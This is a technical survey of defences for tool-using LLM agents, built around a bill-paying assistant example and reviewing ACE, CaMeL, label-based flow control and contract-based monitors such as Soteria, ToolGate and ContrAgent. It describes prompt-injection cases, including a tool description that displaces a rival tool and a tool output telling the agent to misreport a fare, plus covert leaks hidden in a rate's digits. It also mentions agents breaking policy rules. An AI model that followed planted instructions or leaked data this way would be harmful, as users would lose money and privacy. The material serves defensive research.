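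Not every flagged server is dangerous, either. A service that provides public exchange rates has little reason to ask who is calling, and a local server that communicates only with the host that started it is hard for a stranger to reach. The threat is more realistic for servers on the open internet. *Exposed by Design* reports more than 21,000 of these by May 2026. MCP makes authentication optional, and many server implementations leave it out. Huang and colleagues, however, attribute the confusion to server developers who fail to tie each authorisation to the caller that obtained it, rather than to the protocol.

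### Which of the assistant's services can influence which?

Suppose the file and rate services run on the user's machine without isolation. The payment service runs elsewhere, stays logged in to the bank and doesn't check who is calling it. The numbers on the arrows match the routes in the table above.

```
                     1, 2, 3
  +--------------+ ----------> +--------------+
  | file service |             | rate service |
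  +--------------+ <---------- +--------------+
    |         ^      2, 3        |         ^
    | 1, 2, 4 | 2                | 1, 2, 4 | 2
    v         |                  v         |
  +-------------------------------------------+
  |              payment service              |
  +-------------------------------------------+
```

The file service supplies the amount for the payment and the currency code for the rate request. If it misreads the currency, the rate request can return a correct rate for the wrong currency, and that rate can then make the payment wrong. Keeping the payment service on another machine means route 3 can't connect it to the other services, but the open login adds route 4, because either local service could send it a request without involving the assistant.

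The payment service can influence the others only through the model's context. If it reports "payment failed" after a transfer that went through, the assistant may read the invoice again, fetch a new rate and pay the supplier a second time.

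## What do guarantees based on fixed plans and data labels assume about tools?

An ordinary agent's model chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one, so if a payment service wrongly reports that a transfer failed, the agent may pay twice. Some recent designs instead fix the sequence of calls before any tool has returned anything. Many also use information-flow control, which labels data by sensitivity or origin and blocks flows that the labels forbid. These designs can guarantee certain properties of the agent, but each guarantee still assumes something about the tools.

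*ACE* (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), by Li, Mallick and colleagues (NDSS security symposium, February 2026), assumes unusually little about tools. It allows for an attacker who completely controls one or more of the user's tools, including the code, name, description and input format. An earlier label-based design, f-Secure, trusted descriptions and input formats.

### A plan written without seeing the tools

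ACE's first component, the abstract planner, is a language model that receives the user's request but no information about the installed tools. (It can also receive a trusted note about the setting it works in.) It invents the tools it would like to have, which Li and colleagues call abstract apps. Each has a name, a description, and input and output types, but no code. The planner then writes a short program that uses them. For the bill-paying assistant, the program might look like this:

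```python
def main():
    invoice: Invoice = InvoiceReader(path="invoice.pdf")
    rate: float = ExchangeRate(base="EUR", quote="USD")
    amount: float = invoice.total * rate
    receipt: str = PaymentSender(payee=invoice.payee, amount=amount)
    return receipt
```

The language is a cut-down version of Python. It has if-statements and simple loops, but a program can't open files, run new code or import anything except a mathematics library. These limits make it easier to work out what a program can do before running it.

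The concrete planner then looks for an installed tool to stand in for each abstract app. It discards tools whose descriptions differ too much in meaning from the app's, and a language model judges each remaining pair of abstract app and tool separately. Separate judgments block attacks in which one tool's description undermines another tool. In the isolation system IsolateGPT, Li and colleagues got a fare calculator called QuickRide to displace a rival, MetroHail, by adding an instruction to QuickRide's description. This attack fails in ACE because the model doesn't read QuickRide's description when it judges MetroHail. However, a tool can still be chosen because its own description is false.

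The model also writes a thin translation layer between the abstract app and the real tool, for example to turn `base` and `quote` into the `from` and `to` that `get_rate` expects. The specification of `get_rate` is vague about the currency of its result, so the model has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong payment even though every part of ACE has worked as designed.

If several tools fit, ACE prefers the combination that needs the fewest privileges, such as network or file access. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) say that each tool's developer declares these privileges. A developer gains little by understating them, because the tool would then run without the access it needs.

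### Running the plan in separate containers

After the plan passes a check on its data flows, a trusted program called the orchestrator runs it. The orchestrator starts one container for the plan and a separate container for each tool, and gives each only the privileges it needs. The containers have no direct connection to each other, and the plan's container can't open files or call tools by itself. When the plan reaches `ExchangeRate`, it sends a request to the orchestrator and waits. The orchestrator checks the arguments against the tool's input format, passes them to the rate service's container, checks the type of the result and returns it to the plan. It also stops any tool that exceeds its time or resource limit.

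This removes two of the routes by which a fault in one service could reach the others. The services no longer share a model's context, and they share the machine only as far as their privileges allow. A wrong output can still become another tool's input, because the plan requires that output to be passed on.

### How labels keep bank details out of an email

The data-flow check uses a lattice, a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining them. The order, written ⊑, means "may flow into". The rule, called the join and written ⊔, combines two labels into the lowest label that both may flow into. In Li and colleagues' example, each label is a set of categories drawn from medical, financial and personal. One label may flow into another if the second contains every category in the first, and the join of two labels is their union. Data labelled {financial} can therefore flow into {financial,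 personal} but not into {personal}.

Each tool has a fixed label, its clearance. Let ℓ stand for "the label of", and suppose the plan calls a tool f with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and stores the result in a variable y. ACE requires that

**ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ) ⊑ ℓ(f)**

and then sets

**ℓ(y) ← ℓ(f)**

The first rule stops a tool from receiving data above its clearance. The second gives a result the tool's whole label, even if every input was public, because the tool may have drawn on any secret it is cleared to hold. For example, a tool could take no input and return a password. Arithmetic inside the plan sends no data out, so its result takes the join of the labels involved.

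Li and colleagues apply the rules to a two-line plan that loads the user's bank details and emails them to someone. The tool `load_bank_details` has the clearance {financial}, so its result is labelled {financial}. The tool `send_email` has the clearance {personal}. Data labelled {financial} may not flow into a tool with the clearance {personal}, so ACE rejects the plan before either tool runs.

Some leaks are less direct. In another example, a loop sends a variable over the network and then loads the bank details into it, so the first pass sends an empty string and the second sends the details. ACE catches this by recalculating the labels until they stop changing. A plan can also leak information about a secret without copying it, such as by writing "0" if the secret begins with 0 and "1" otherwise. ACE therefore adds the label of an if-statement's condition to everything the plan assigns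 inside that statement.

For the bill-paying assistant, suitable clearances would give these results:

| Step | Label of inputs | Tool's clearance | Label of result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the invoice | ∅ | {financial} | {financial} |
| Get the rate | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Multiply total by rate | {financial} | No tool involved | {financial} |
| Send the payment | {financial} | {financial} | {financial} |

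The empty set ∅ is the label for public data. All four steps pass, and the rate service receives only two currency codes.

This assumes that the user has labeled the request public. ACE adds the request's label to every flow because the plan comes from the request. A user could reasonably consider "pay this 1,000-euro invoice" financial information, which would make even the codes "EUR" and "USD" too sensitive for the rate service. The user could give the rate service financial clearance to get the payment through, but ACE would then also accept a plan that sent the service the entire invoice.

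### What a faulty tool can still do

The guarantee about the order of calls holds up best when a tool is faulty. In ACE, a tool's output is a value of a declared type, and no model reads it to decide what to do next. Li and colleagues had QuickRide return an instruction to misreport MetroHail's fare. IsolateGPT followed the instruction and gave the user a false price of $85. ACE required a number from QuickRide, so it reported a type error and gave MetroHail's correct fare.

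The type check is less useful for text, because an instruction is also a valid string. ACE would pass it to the next tool in the plan as data. If that tool contained a language model, the model might follow the instruction, though only with that tool's privileges.

Tool outputs can also determine which of the planner's prewritten branches runs. Suppose the planner adds a loop, which ACE's language allows, that repeats the payment until the payment service reports success. If the service keeps reporting failure even though the transfers went through, the assistant will keep paying the supplier, as the plan specifies. So the guarantee restricts which calls can happen and in what order, but the number of calls may still depend on a tool.

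The guarantee also relies on the container that runs the plan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator can't track the plan's progress, so it can't verify that a requested call is the next one. Attacks that break out of a container are outside their scope.

Confidentiality depends much more on the tools, because the check covers only the flows that appear in the plan. The PDF converter described earlier uploads files to an outside service. It would need financial clearance to read invoices, and a plan that gave it an invoice would pass the check. Only the container could stop the upload, and only if the tool had no network access. The rate service does need a network connection, so anything it receives can leave the machine, and ACE protects data in this case by sending the service very little.

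A wrong clearance can also hide a leak. Suppose the rate service is labelled ∅ but can read a bank statement because of a mistake in its privileges. It could return 1.1000482, with part of an account number in the last digits. ACE would label this rate as public and let any tool receive it, because the pessimistic rule covers secrets only up to the tool's clearance, and this secret is above it. In the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues warn that the user has to label every source of information correctly, because the analysis can't detect leaks from a mislabelled source.

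*SPA* (2026) describes a more flexible rule, in which a result's label is the join of its inputs' labels and a separate output label that the tool declares. For example, a payment service with financial clearance could return a list of bank holidays as public data, whereas ACE would treat the list as financial. This would block fewer harmless plans, but it adds another declaration that somebody can get wrong.

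Neither the plan nor these labels guarantee that a tool's output is true. If a tool returns an incorrect rate of 11.0, that value has the right type, arrives at the right step and goes only where the labels allow, so the assistant still pays 11,000 dollars.

Integrity labels, which record how much the source of some data is trusted, don't solve this either, because a source's label is the same for every value it returns. A result gets the label of its least trusted input. If the rate service is labeled untrusted and the payment service accepts only trusted amounts, the assistant can't pay even when the rate is a correct 1.10. If the rate service is labeled trusted, the incorrect rate of 11.0 is accepted too.

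A person can make an exception by endorsing a particular value, which changes its label to trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) uses endorsements to reduce interruptions. In its example, endorsing an email that contains a ten-item to-do list replaces ten separate approvals. One endorsement would also be enough for ten invoices in euros, but a user who glanced at 1.11 and endorsed it would have approved ten slightly wrong payments.

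### How ACE performed in tests

Li and colleagues tested ACE on two benchmarks in which a tool returns text with planted instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, built from 17 ordinary tools and 52 that an attacker wants the agent to call. ACE never called any of the attacker's tools. In 2,000 trials from Agent Security Bench, it called an attacker's tool three times, though not because of the planted text. In one case, the user wanted to know the risks of investing in a new sector, the planner invented an abstract app for analysing market data, and the description of the attacker's `MarketAnalysisTool` matched that app.

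Li and colleagues don't count these three calls as security violations, since the tool fitted the task. That is fair for a test of prompt injection, but the result is less reassuring for containment, because ACE selected an attacker's tool based on its description.

No attacks succeeded on InjecAgent, which mainly confirms that the design works as expected, since text returned by a tool cannot add a call to the plan. The result is still better than that of StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. StruQ let 7% of the attacks through when built on the small Mistral-7B model. But the benchmarks use simulated tools, and they measure which tools ran without checking whether the outputs were correct. An assistant that called the right rate service would pass even if the service returned the wrong rate of 11.0.

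ACE's security measures caused some tasks to fail. The figures below show how often it successfully ran the tool that each InjecAgent case required.

| Model | Right tool matched | Ran without error once matched | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, with o3-mini for matching | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

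Agent Security Bench counted a run as a success if the agent called at least one suitable tool, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both had success rates of at least 86%. A third benchmark, from LangChain, did check the final answers. Its hardest tasks involve questions about a small database, such as whether Bob and Alice live in the same city. GPT-4o answered 81.0% of these correctly and GPT-4.1 85.7%, but GPT-4o combined with o3-mini answered only 66.7%.

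All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Today's models would probably write better plans and match tools more reliably, so the utility scores are likely out of date. The injection result should change less, because it comes mostly from the system's structure.

Matching gets slower and more expensive as the number of tools grows, since the model may have to judge every pair. An average request using GPT-4o cost 55 cents and took 20 seconds with 26 tools, compared with one cent and 11 seconds with a single tool.

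Li and colleagues chose Python because language models write it well, but its run-time behaviour is so complex that they offer no formal guarantee that ACE's privacy protections are sound. As future work, they suggest a purpose-built language in which one could try to prove non-interference, the property that secret inputs never affect public outputs. For now, ACE's confidentiality depends partly on careful engineering, even if every tool is honest and has the right clearance.

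### CaMeL assumes that the tools work

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design (Debenedetti et al., 2025), resembles ACE but assumes more. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A "privileged" language model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python that calls the available tools. A second, "quarantined" model extracts details from untrusted text, such as an address from an email, and cannot use tools. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may read it.

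Each tool has a policy that uses these tags. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in the last email. The quarantined model finds the address, and the interpreter records that it came from the email. The policy for `send_email` accepts only a trusted recipient, so if the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user to approve the message. ACE decides on a tool as a whole before the plan runs, whereas CaMeL can distinguish two addresses when the program is about to use them.

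According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' implementations can be trusted and that only the data may be hostile. CaMeL is therefore designed to handle a hostile email delivered by a trustworthy email tool. In the formula *if bᵢ ∈ Sᵢ for every i, then P*, it assumes that bᵢ ∈ Sᵢ for every i.

This assumption is reasonable for a company that writes and tests its own tools, but it fits public MCP servers poorly, because about one in ten of their tools behaves in a way that doesn't match its description.

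Part of CaMeL's protection should still hold when a tool is faulty. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on tool results, so a wrong exchange rate can't add a call. The policies are more vulnerable because they depend on the tags. Suppose the file service's specification marks everything in the invoice folder as the user's own work, although suppliers send most of the files. Suppliers' account numbers would then count as trusted, including a fraudulent one in a forged invoice, and a policy of paying only trusted accounts would approve a transfer to it.

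Even with perfect tools, somebody has to write the policies. The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, lists "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them" as a limitation. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this and says that he has trouble with such policies himself, despite two decades of work in application security.

### Who supplies the labels?

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which labels and rules an agent needs. The method starts from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis that engineers use in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. This analysis looks for harm that arises from how components interact, even when none of them has failed.

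Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues concerned. Although every tool works correctly, the email reveals why the meeting moved.

The analysis begins with the people affected and what they value, such as the user's privacy. It turns each value into a possible loss and identifies behaviour that could cause it. The developers then decide which losses matter enough to prevent, write a requirement for each, and turn the requirements into rules that a program can enforce. In the example, one rule requires an email to exclude any data that is private to its recipient, and another requires each change to an event to lead directly to one email per attendee. The program can block a flow, require it, allow it without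 asking or refer it to the user.

Such a program needs to know which data is private and which tools send data out. MCP's present annotations are optional hints, so Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to declare three things:

- its capabilities, such as whether it can only read or also write
- the confidentiality of its data
- whether its outputs are verified or untrusted

A label could also have the value "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user.

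They tested the idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches all possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found ways for private data to reach an outside email. With them, it found none, and harmless tasks such as rescheduling an event remained possible. The model takes the labels as given, so the result holds only if they are true. They had yet to build the planned program that would enforce the rules on real agents.

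Even when labels are compulsory, a developer can fill them in carelessly or dishonestly. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For an open market, they suggest restricting agents to tools from trusted vendors, certifying labels or, eventually, checking some labels against the tools' code.

Applying the hazard analysis to the bill-paying assistant would identify "the supplier receives the wrong amount" as a loss. None of the three labels can express this, because it requires a condition on the value itself, which a contract can specify.

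*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels the output of a tool with no labels yet as "Unknown" and lets the agent keep working with it. When a later call depends on the missing label, a registered procedure must supply one, or the system blocks the call. Developers can therefore add labels gradually, without guessing at the start whether an unlabelled tool is safe.

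APPA also accounts for tools whose outputs don't match their declarations by checking the labels before a call and again on the returned data. The first check matters most for tools that read and send in one step. For example, one test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A system that considered only the data the agent already held would allow the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. APPA blocks the call because it adds the tool's declared label in advance.

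This works only if the tool declares that it reads the ledger. Otherwise the first check passes, and the email has already gone out by the time the second check runs. Checking the result can keep bad data out of the agent's later work, but it can't undo what a tool did while producing that result.

### Are tools part of the trusted computing base?

Researchers seem to disagree about whether tools belong in the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally leaves them out, but Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, write that "tool schemas are part of the trusted computing base". They use "schemas" to mean the definitions that describe a tool to the model and specify how the host calls it. They note that schemas can be poisoned, be too vague (for example, a `send_message` tool with no limits on recipients)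 or stop matching the code.

The two positions are mostly compatible, because one concerns a tool's code and the other concerns statements about the tool. The trusted computing base can include the rate service's clearance but exclude its code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts security labels, and the machinery that propagates them, as trusted wherever an agent uses information-flow control. Kravchenko and colleagues separate trusted from untrusted parts in nearly the same way. They trust the declarations about each tool, distrust responses from third-party tools, and leave malformed tool code outside the scope of their proofs.

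The papers differ more sharply on whether to count the model as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes it from the trusted components, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt, along with the sandboxes and the programs that validate schemas. ACE is closer to the survey. Its most trusted component is its abstract planner, and if the planner misinterprets the request, the rest of the system will carry out the wrong plan.

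How much ACE must trust a tool depends on the guarantee. It can keep its calls in order without trusting anything the rate service's developer has written. It has to rely on the service's clearance to keep data confidential, and also on the service's code to pay the right amount, because no other part of the system has the exchange rate.

The distinction between code and statements is also weaker when the same person writes both. If the rate service's author declares that it sends no data out, and the host accepts this without being able to enforce it, confidentiality depends on the author's code, even if a diagram places that code outside the trusted computing base. For a currency converter that uses a stored table of rates, the host can remove this dependence by running the converter in a container without network access. A service that fetches live rates needs a connection, so the host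 would have to restrict which destinations it can reach.

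## Can contracts make the assumptions about a tool explicit and checkable?

A contract sets conditions on the values themselves, so it can distinguish a rate of 11.0 from a rate of 1.10. Information-flow labels can keep an invoice away from the rate service, but they treat both rates the same way.

### Preconditions and postconditions

The condition that must hold before a call is the tool's precondition, and the condition that must hold after the tool returns is its postcondition. Computer scientists usually write the two around the code they describe, in a notation that goes back to a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare on proving programs correct:

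**{P} t {Q}**

This means that if P holds when tool t starts, Q holds when it returns. The bill-paying assistant's contracts might look like this, with the exchange rate limited to 2% either side of yesterday's 1.10:

| Tool | Precondition | Postcondition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the invoice | The file exists | `total` is the amount on the invoice |
| Get the rate | Both currency codes are valid | 1.078 ≤ `rate` ≤ 1.122 |
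| Send the payment | 0 < `amount` ≤ 1,150 | Exactly `amount` leaves the account, once |

The tool's author makes promises only about calls that meet the precondition. If the assistant asks for the rate between euros and a currency that doesn't exist, the rate service can return anything without breaking its contract.

The host can test the rate's postcondition by comparing numbers, but it can't test the payment's postcondition that way because it gets back only the payment service's own receipt. A contract's value depends largely on whether the host can test its postconditions. If the host tests a postcondition and stops when the test fails, the later steps no longer rely on the tool for that property. Without a test, the contract makes the assumption explicit, but the later steps still rely on the tool to satisfy it.

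### How one false postcondition undoes a proof

These contracts turn the earlier argument that no more than 1,150 dollars leaves the account into five lines:

1. `total` = 1,000, by the file tool's postcondition.
2. `rate` ≤ 1.122, by the rate tool's postcondition.
3. The host multiplies them, so `amount` ≤ 1,122.
4. This is below 1,150 (and above zero), so the payment tool's precondition holds.
5. By the payment tool's postcondition, exactly `amount` leaves the account, which is at most 1,122 dollars.

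Suppose the host tests nothing and the rate service returns 11.0. Line 2 is then false, so lines 3 and 4 no longer follow. Line 5 no longer follows either, because the payment service's contract guarantees its behavior only for amounts up to 1,150 dollars and allows it to do anything with a request for 11,000. The fault in the rate service means the payment service's guarantee no longer applies, even though the payment service's code is correct.

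This style of argument is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component's guarantee is conditional on the other components meeting theirs, so people can check the components separately. The file service's developer doesn't need to see the rate service's code, only to state a condition, such as "nobody else changes the invoice folder". The drawback is that a breach by one component can void another's guarantee. If the rate service overwrites an invoice, that condition fails, and the file service's guarantee no longer holds.

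### Soteria stops the run

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an agent's plan before any tool runs. A language model drafts a contract for each tool from the tool's documentation. It also drafts policy rules about sequences of calls. One airline rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it. The researchers then correct the drafts by hand.

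For each task, a model writes a plan in a restricted language, and an automated verifier called Dafny checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy rules. The verifier can't know what a tool will return, so it works with what the postcondition allows. Let Σ stand for everything known at some step of the plan. A call to tool a with arguments v and result r adds the postcondition Q_a(v, r) to Σ. A later call to tool b with arguments w passes if

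**Σ ⇒ P_b(w)**

where P_b is the precondition of b. For the assistant, this reproduces lines 1 to 4 above.

The proof takes every postcondition as given, which He and colleagues list as its first assumption. The verifier also rejects plans containing intermediate steps that can never run. As a result, a plan that fetched a second rate as a precaution whenever the first exceeded 1.122 would fail verification, because the contract rules out rates that high.

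At run time, Soteria's monitor checks each proposed call and blocks it if it would violate a precondition or a policy rule. The agent then looks for another route through the plan. After the tool returns, the monitor tests the postcondition. If the result fails, Soteria aborts the whole run, on the grounds that the contracts are unsound and the proof is no longer reliable. After an ordinary error, such as a network timeout, the agent may try again.

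Aborting works well for the rate of 11.0, because no money has moved, but less well for the payment service, because the test comes after the transfer. Soteria's postconditions also cover only a tool's inputs and returned result, so a service that paid the supplier twice but returned one normal receipt would pass the test.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models and four alternatives, one of which was an agent with no safeguards. A task counted as a success only if the agent finished it without violating a rule. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

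| Benchmark | Tasks | Soteria | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline customer service | 50 | 88.0% | 56.0% |
| Retail customer service | 114 | 90.4% | 46.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with files and other tools) | 43 | 18.6% | 11.6% |

Soteria recorded no violations with any model, while the best alternative had none in 93% of tasks. The zero is weaker evidence that the method is useful than the task success rates are, because the monitor blocks calls that break the same rules the researchers used for scoring, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The size of the gain in success rate is uncertain. In five repeat runs on the airline tasks with a smaller model and fewer attempts at planning, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the next-best method 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

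The proof contributed less to safety than the monitor did. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, because the agent can depart from its plan. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers switched on the monitor.

The agent commits all of these violations. The formal definition of a conforming run requires preconditions and policy rules to hold, but not postconditions, and none of the study's three research questions concerns a faulty tool. The scores therefore don't measure how often the abort rule would catch a faulty tool.

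### ToolGate tries another tool

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, respond to a bad result differently. Their system keeps a trusted state, a typed list of facts the agent may rely on, such as the user's location or a temperature that has passed its checks. If S is the trusted state before a call and r is the result, the state afterwards is

**S′ = Update(S, r) if r is well formed and satisfies the postcondition, and S′ = S otherwise**

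ToolGate also keeps rejected results out of the model's reasoning, so an exchange rate of 11.0 would never reach the context in which the assistant calculates the payment.

After a rejection, ToolGate marks the tool as failed and tries the next suitable one. In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the contract also requires humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer. A second tool returns the same temperature and conditions with a humidity of 65%, and ToolGate accepts the result. The extra call was harmless, but the user had never asked about humidity, so the example shows how a contract can reject a good answer.

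Trying another tool is sensible when the tools only read data, but it could be expensive when they make payments. Suppose a payment service transfers 1,100 dollars to a supplier and returns a receipt with a missing field. The published algorithm would leave the trusted state unchanged and call the next payment service, which would pay the supplier again. Soteria's abort is safer here, though someone must then find out what happened.

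In tests with GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across three groups from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, compared with 51.5% for ToolChain*, the best alternative. On ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web services, ToolGate led by about three percentage points. These margins are modest. On the 33 MCP-Universe tasks that involve code repositories, the lead was two tasks.

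The comparison with parts of ToolGate switched off is more informative. The MCP-Universe average fell to 52.5% without precondition checks and to 46.2% without postcondition checks, so checking results contributed more to the score than checking calls before they ran. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls on this benchmark, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards. More than half of the rejections after the tool ran were for empty results, which a service can return with a success code. Some of these empty results may have been correct, since a search can legitimately find nothing.

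I'd treat the exact figures with some caution, because the paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate when models should refuse to use a tool, but the rest of the paper describes a different project.

ToolGate's safety theorem has the same condition as Soteria's: every step is safe if all the contracts are sound. A contract is sound if any result that passes its postcondition leaves the trusted state consistent. The result doesn't have to be true, so if the contract accepts 1.11, ToolGate will store 1.11 as a trusted fact even if that value is wrong.

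### Whose promise was broken?

When a payment goes wrong, the contracts can also help establish whether the agent or a tool was at fault. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor built for this purpose. Each of its contracts has an assumption about the agent's surroundings, including tool results and user input, and a guarantee about the agent's actions.

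Let the assumption be that every rate the assistant receives is within 2% of yesterday's, and let the guarantee be that it never requests a payment above 1,150 dollars. ContrAgent would give these verdicts on recorded runs:

| Rate returned | Payment requested | Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 | $1,100 | Holds | Holds | ACTIVE |
| 1.10 | $11,000 | Holds | Broken | FAIL |
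| 11.0 | $11,000 | Broken | Broken | IDLE |

FAIL means that the agent broke its promise while its surroundings kept theirs. IDLE means that the assumption failed, so the contract no longer asks anything of the agent. (ContrAgent's published vocabulary can compare numbers in a call's arguments but only matches patterns in a tool's results, so the 2% rule would need a small addition.)

On its own, the IDLE verdict would be dangerous, because one wrong rate would free the agent from its payment limit. ContrAgent avoids this by reporting separately on the agent and its surroundings and intervening if either has permanently broken a contract. In live use, it could withhold the 11.0 from the agent before the agent requested any payment. Xiao and colleagues note that any side effects of the call would remain.

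A violated assumption narrows down what went wrong but doesn't identify it. The rate service may have failed, or the euro may really have moved by 3% overnight, in which case the assumption was wrong.

The monitor can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as "at most one payment per task". If the payment service falsely reported that a transfer had failed, this rule would stop the assistant from paying again. If the report was true, the supplier would go unpaid, but a person could then look into it.

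Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on 280 customer-service tasks from the SOPBench benchmark, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any written procedure, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but refused only 32% of those it should have refused. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedure in the prompt achieved 64% and 94%, and having a second model judge each call achieved 24% and 98%. With a weaker model, the refusal rate fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent because its verdicts come from ordinary code. As with Soteria, the test measured whether agents follow rules, and the tools themselves behaved normally.

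### A proof with every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and requires the agent to supply a proof with each call. The agent runs in a sandbox, and a trusted program called the Airlock holds its tools. In the main example, an agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock runs a call only if it comes with a valid proof that these constraints will hold throughout. The check works even if the agent is careless or hostile, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

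Every tool comes with a model of its possible effects. A state records whatever the contract needs to know, such as the money committed so far. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the model, a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′. If C is the contract's constraint, the agent has to prove that

**for every s′, if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)**

It must prove this for every permitted starting state consistent with what it can observe, and also show that the model allows at least one s′. Without the second requirement, a call outside the model's scope would pass automatically. The model serves as a postcondition but is more demanding, because it covers the states during a call as well as the final one.

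The proof is about the model, and the real tool may behave differently. Three of the framework's conditions close most of that gap. The examples below assume a payment model in which spending rises by at most the requested 1,100 dollars.

| Condition | Requirement | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The model includes every state the tool can actually reach | The bank adds a $60 fee, and the ledger shows $1,160 |
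| Fidelity | The recorded state remains a correct description of the world | The bank adds a $60 fee, but the ledger still shows $1,100 |
| Isolation | The agent affects the system only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent finds the bank password and logs in by itself |

In the first two cases, the Airlock would have accepted a valid proof that spending stayed below 1,150 dollars, and the account would still have lost 1,160. (A separate condition, adequacy, requires the constraint to express the protection that the parties actually want.)

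Isolation makes tools much easier to check. If an agent could delete emails directly while one of its tools was reading the mailbox, the tool's possible effects would depend on the agent, and coverage might need a new argument for each agent. Under isolation, the agent contributes only the call's input, which is fixed when the call starts. Everything that happens during the call could therefore have happened with the same input and no agent running. If coverage and fidelity hold with no agent running, they hold for every agent, so a firm can change models without examining its tools again.

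But this condition confines only the agent, not the tools. Ciliberto and colleagues say the argument still depends on the tool's code staying within its model, the host running the Airlock correctly and protecting its records, and external services keeping to their own specifications. The Airlock usually can't establish for itself whether an external service does so. It can authenticate a response to confirm who sent it, but this won't reveal that the 11.0 returned by the real rate service is wrong.

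The framework also specifies when separately checked tools can safely run together. A payment module and a booking module can each have proofs of coverage and fidelity, and these proofs combine if, while either module waits, the other disturbs it only in ways its model allows. A rate service that overwrites an invoice fails this test, so separate proofs about the two services would not support a conclusion about both. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in the proof language Lean. Whether a given bank or rate provider meets the conditions remains uncertain.

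### Who writes the contracts?

Someone has to write a contract for every tool. The tool's documentation is the obvious source, but it is unreliable because about one in ten public MCP tools doesn't match its description. Formalising the rules for Soteria took a few hours per benchmark, most of it spent reading policies and checking the model's drafts.

*Contract2Tool* (2026) automates more of this by having a model generate preconditions, effects and a risk level from evidence about each tool. It then converts the output to a fixed vocabulary, which deals with synonyms, duplicates and malformed entries, but the resulting contract can still describe the tool incorrectly.

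Small mistakes in a contract can also cause false alarms. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), a study of contracts written by language models, describes a postcondition that required a square-root function's error to be less than a set tolerance. The correct program allowed the error to equal the tolerance, so the checker reported a bug that wasn't there. Another contract had no precondition, so the checker reported a failure on inputs that the function was never meant to handle. In Soteria, a false alarm from a postcondition would abort a sound run.

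### A 2% rule for the exchange rate

The rate contract needs only a few lines of code in the host, and it deals with the familiar deviations as follows:

| Behaviour of the rate service | 2% check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns 11.0 | Rejects | No payment |
| Returns 0.909 (euros per dollar) | Rejects | No payment |
| Returns 1.11 | Accepts | Overpayment of $10 |
| Returns 1.10, and reads files it has no need of | Accepts | Payment correct, private data exposed to the service |

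The check rejects the decimal slip and the inverted rate. It accepts 1.11 but rejects anything above 1.122, which limits any overpayment on this invoice to 22 dollars.

That limit depends on where yesterday's rate comes from. If the host stores the last rate it accepted from the same service, a malicious provider can raise the rate by 2% a day and pass the check every time. After five days the service could return 1.214, and the firm would overpay by about 114 dollars. A reference rate from an independent source prevents this drift, but the assistant then also relies on that source.

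A tighter limit would reduce the possible loss but reject more genuine rates. On a day when the euro rose by 3%, the 2% rule would block a correct payment.

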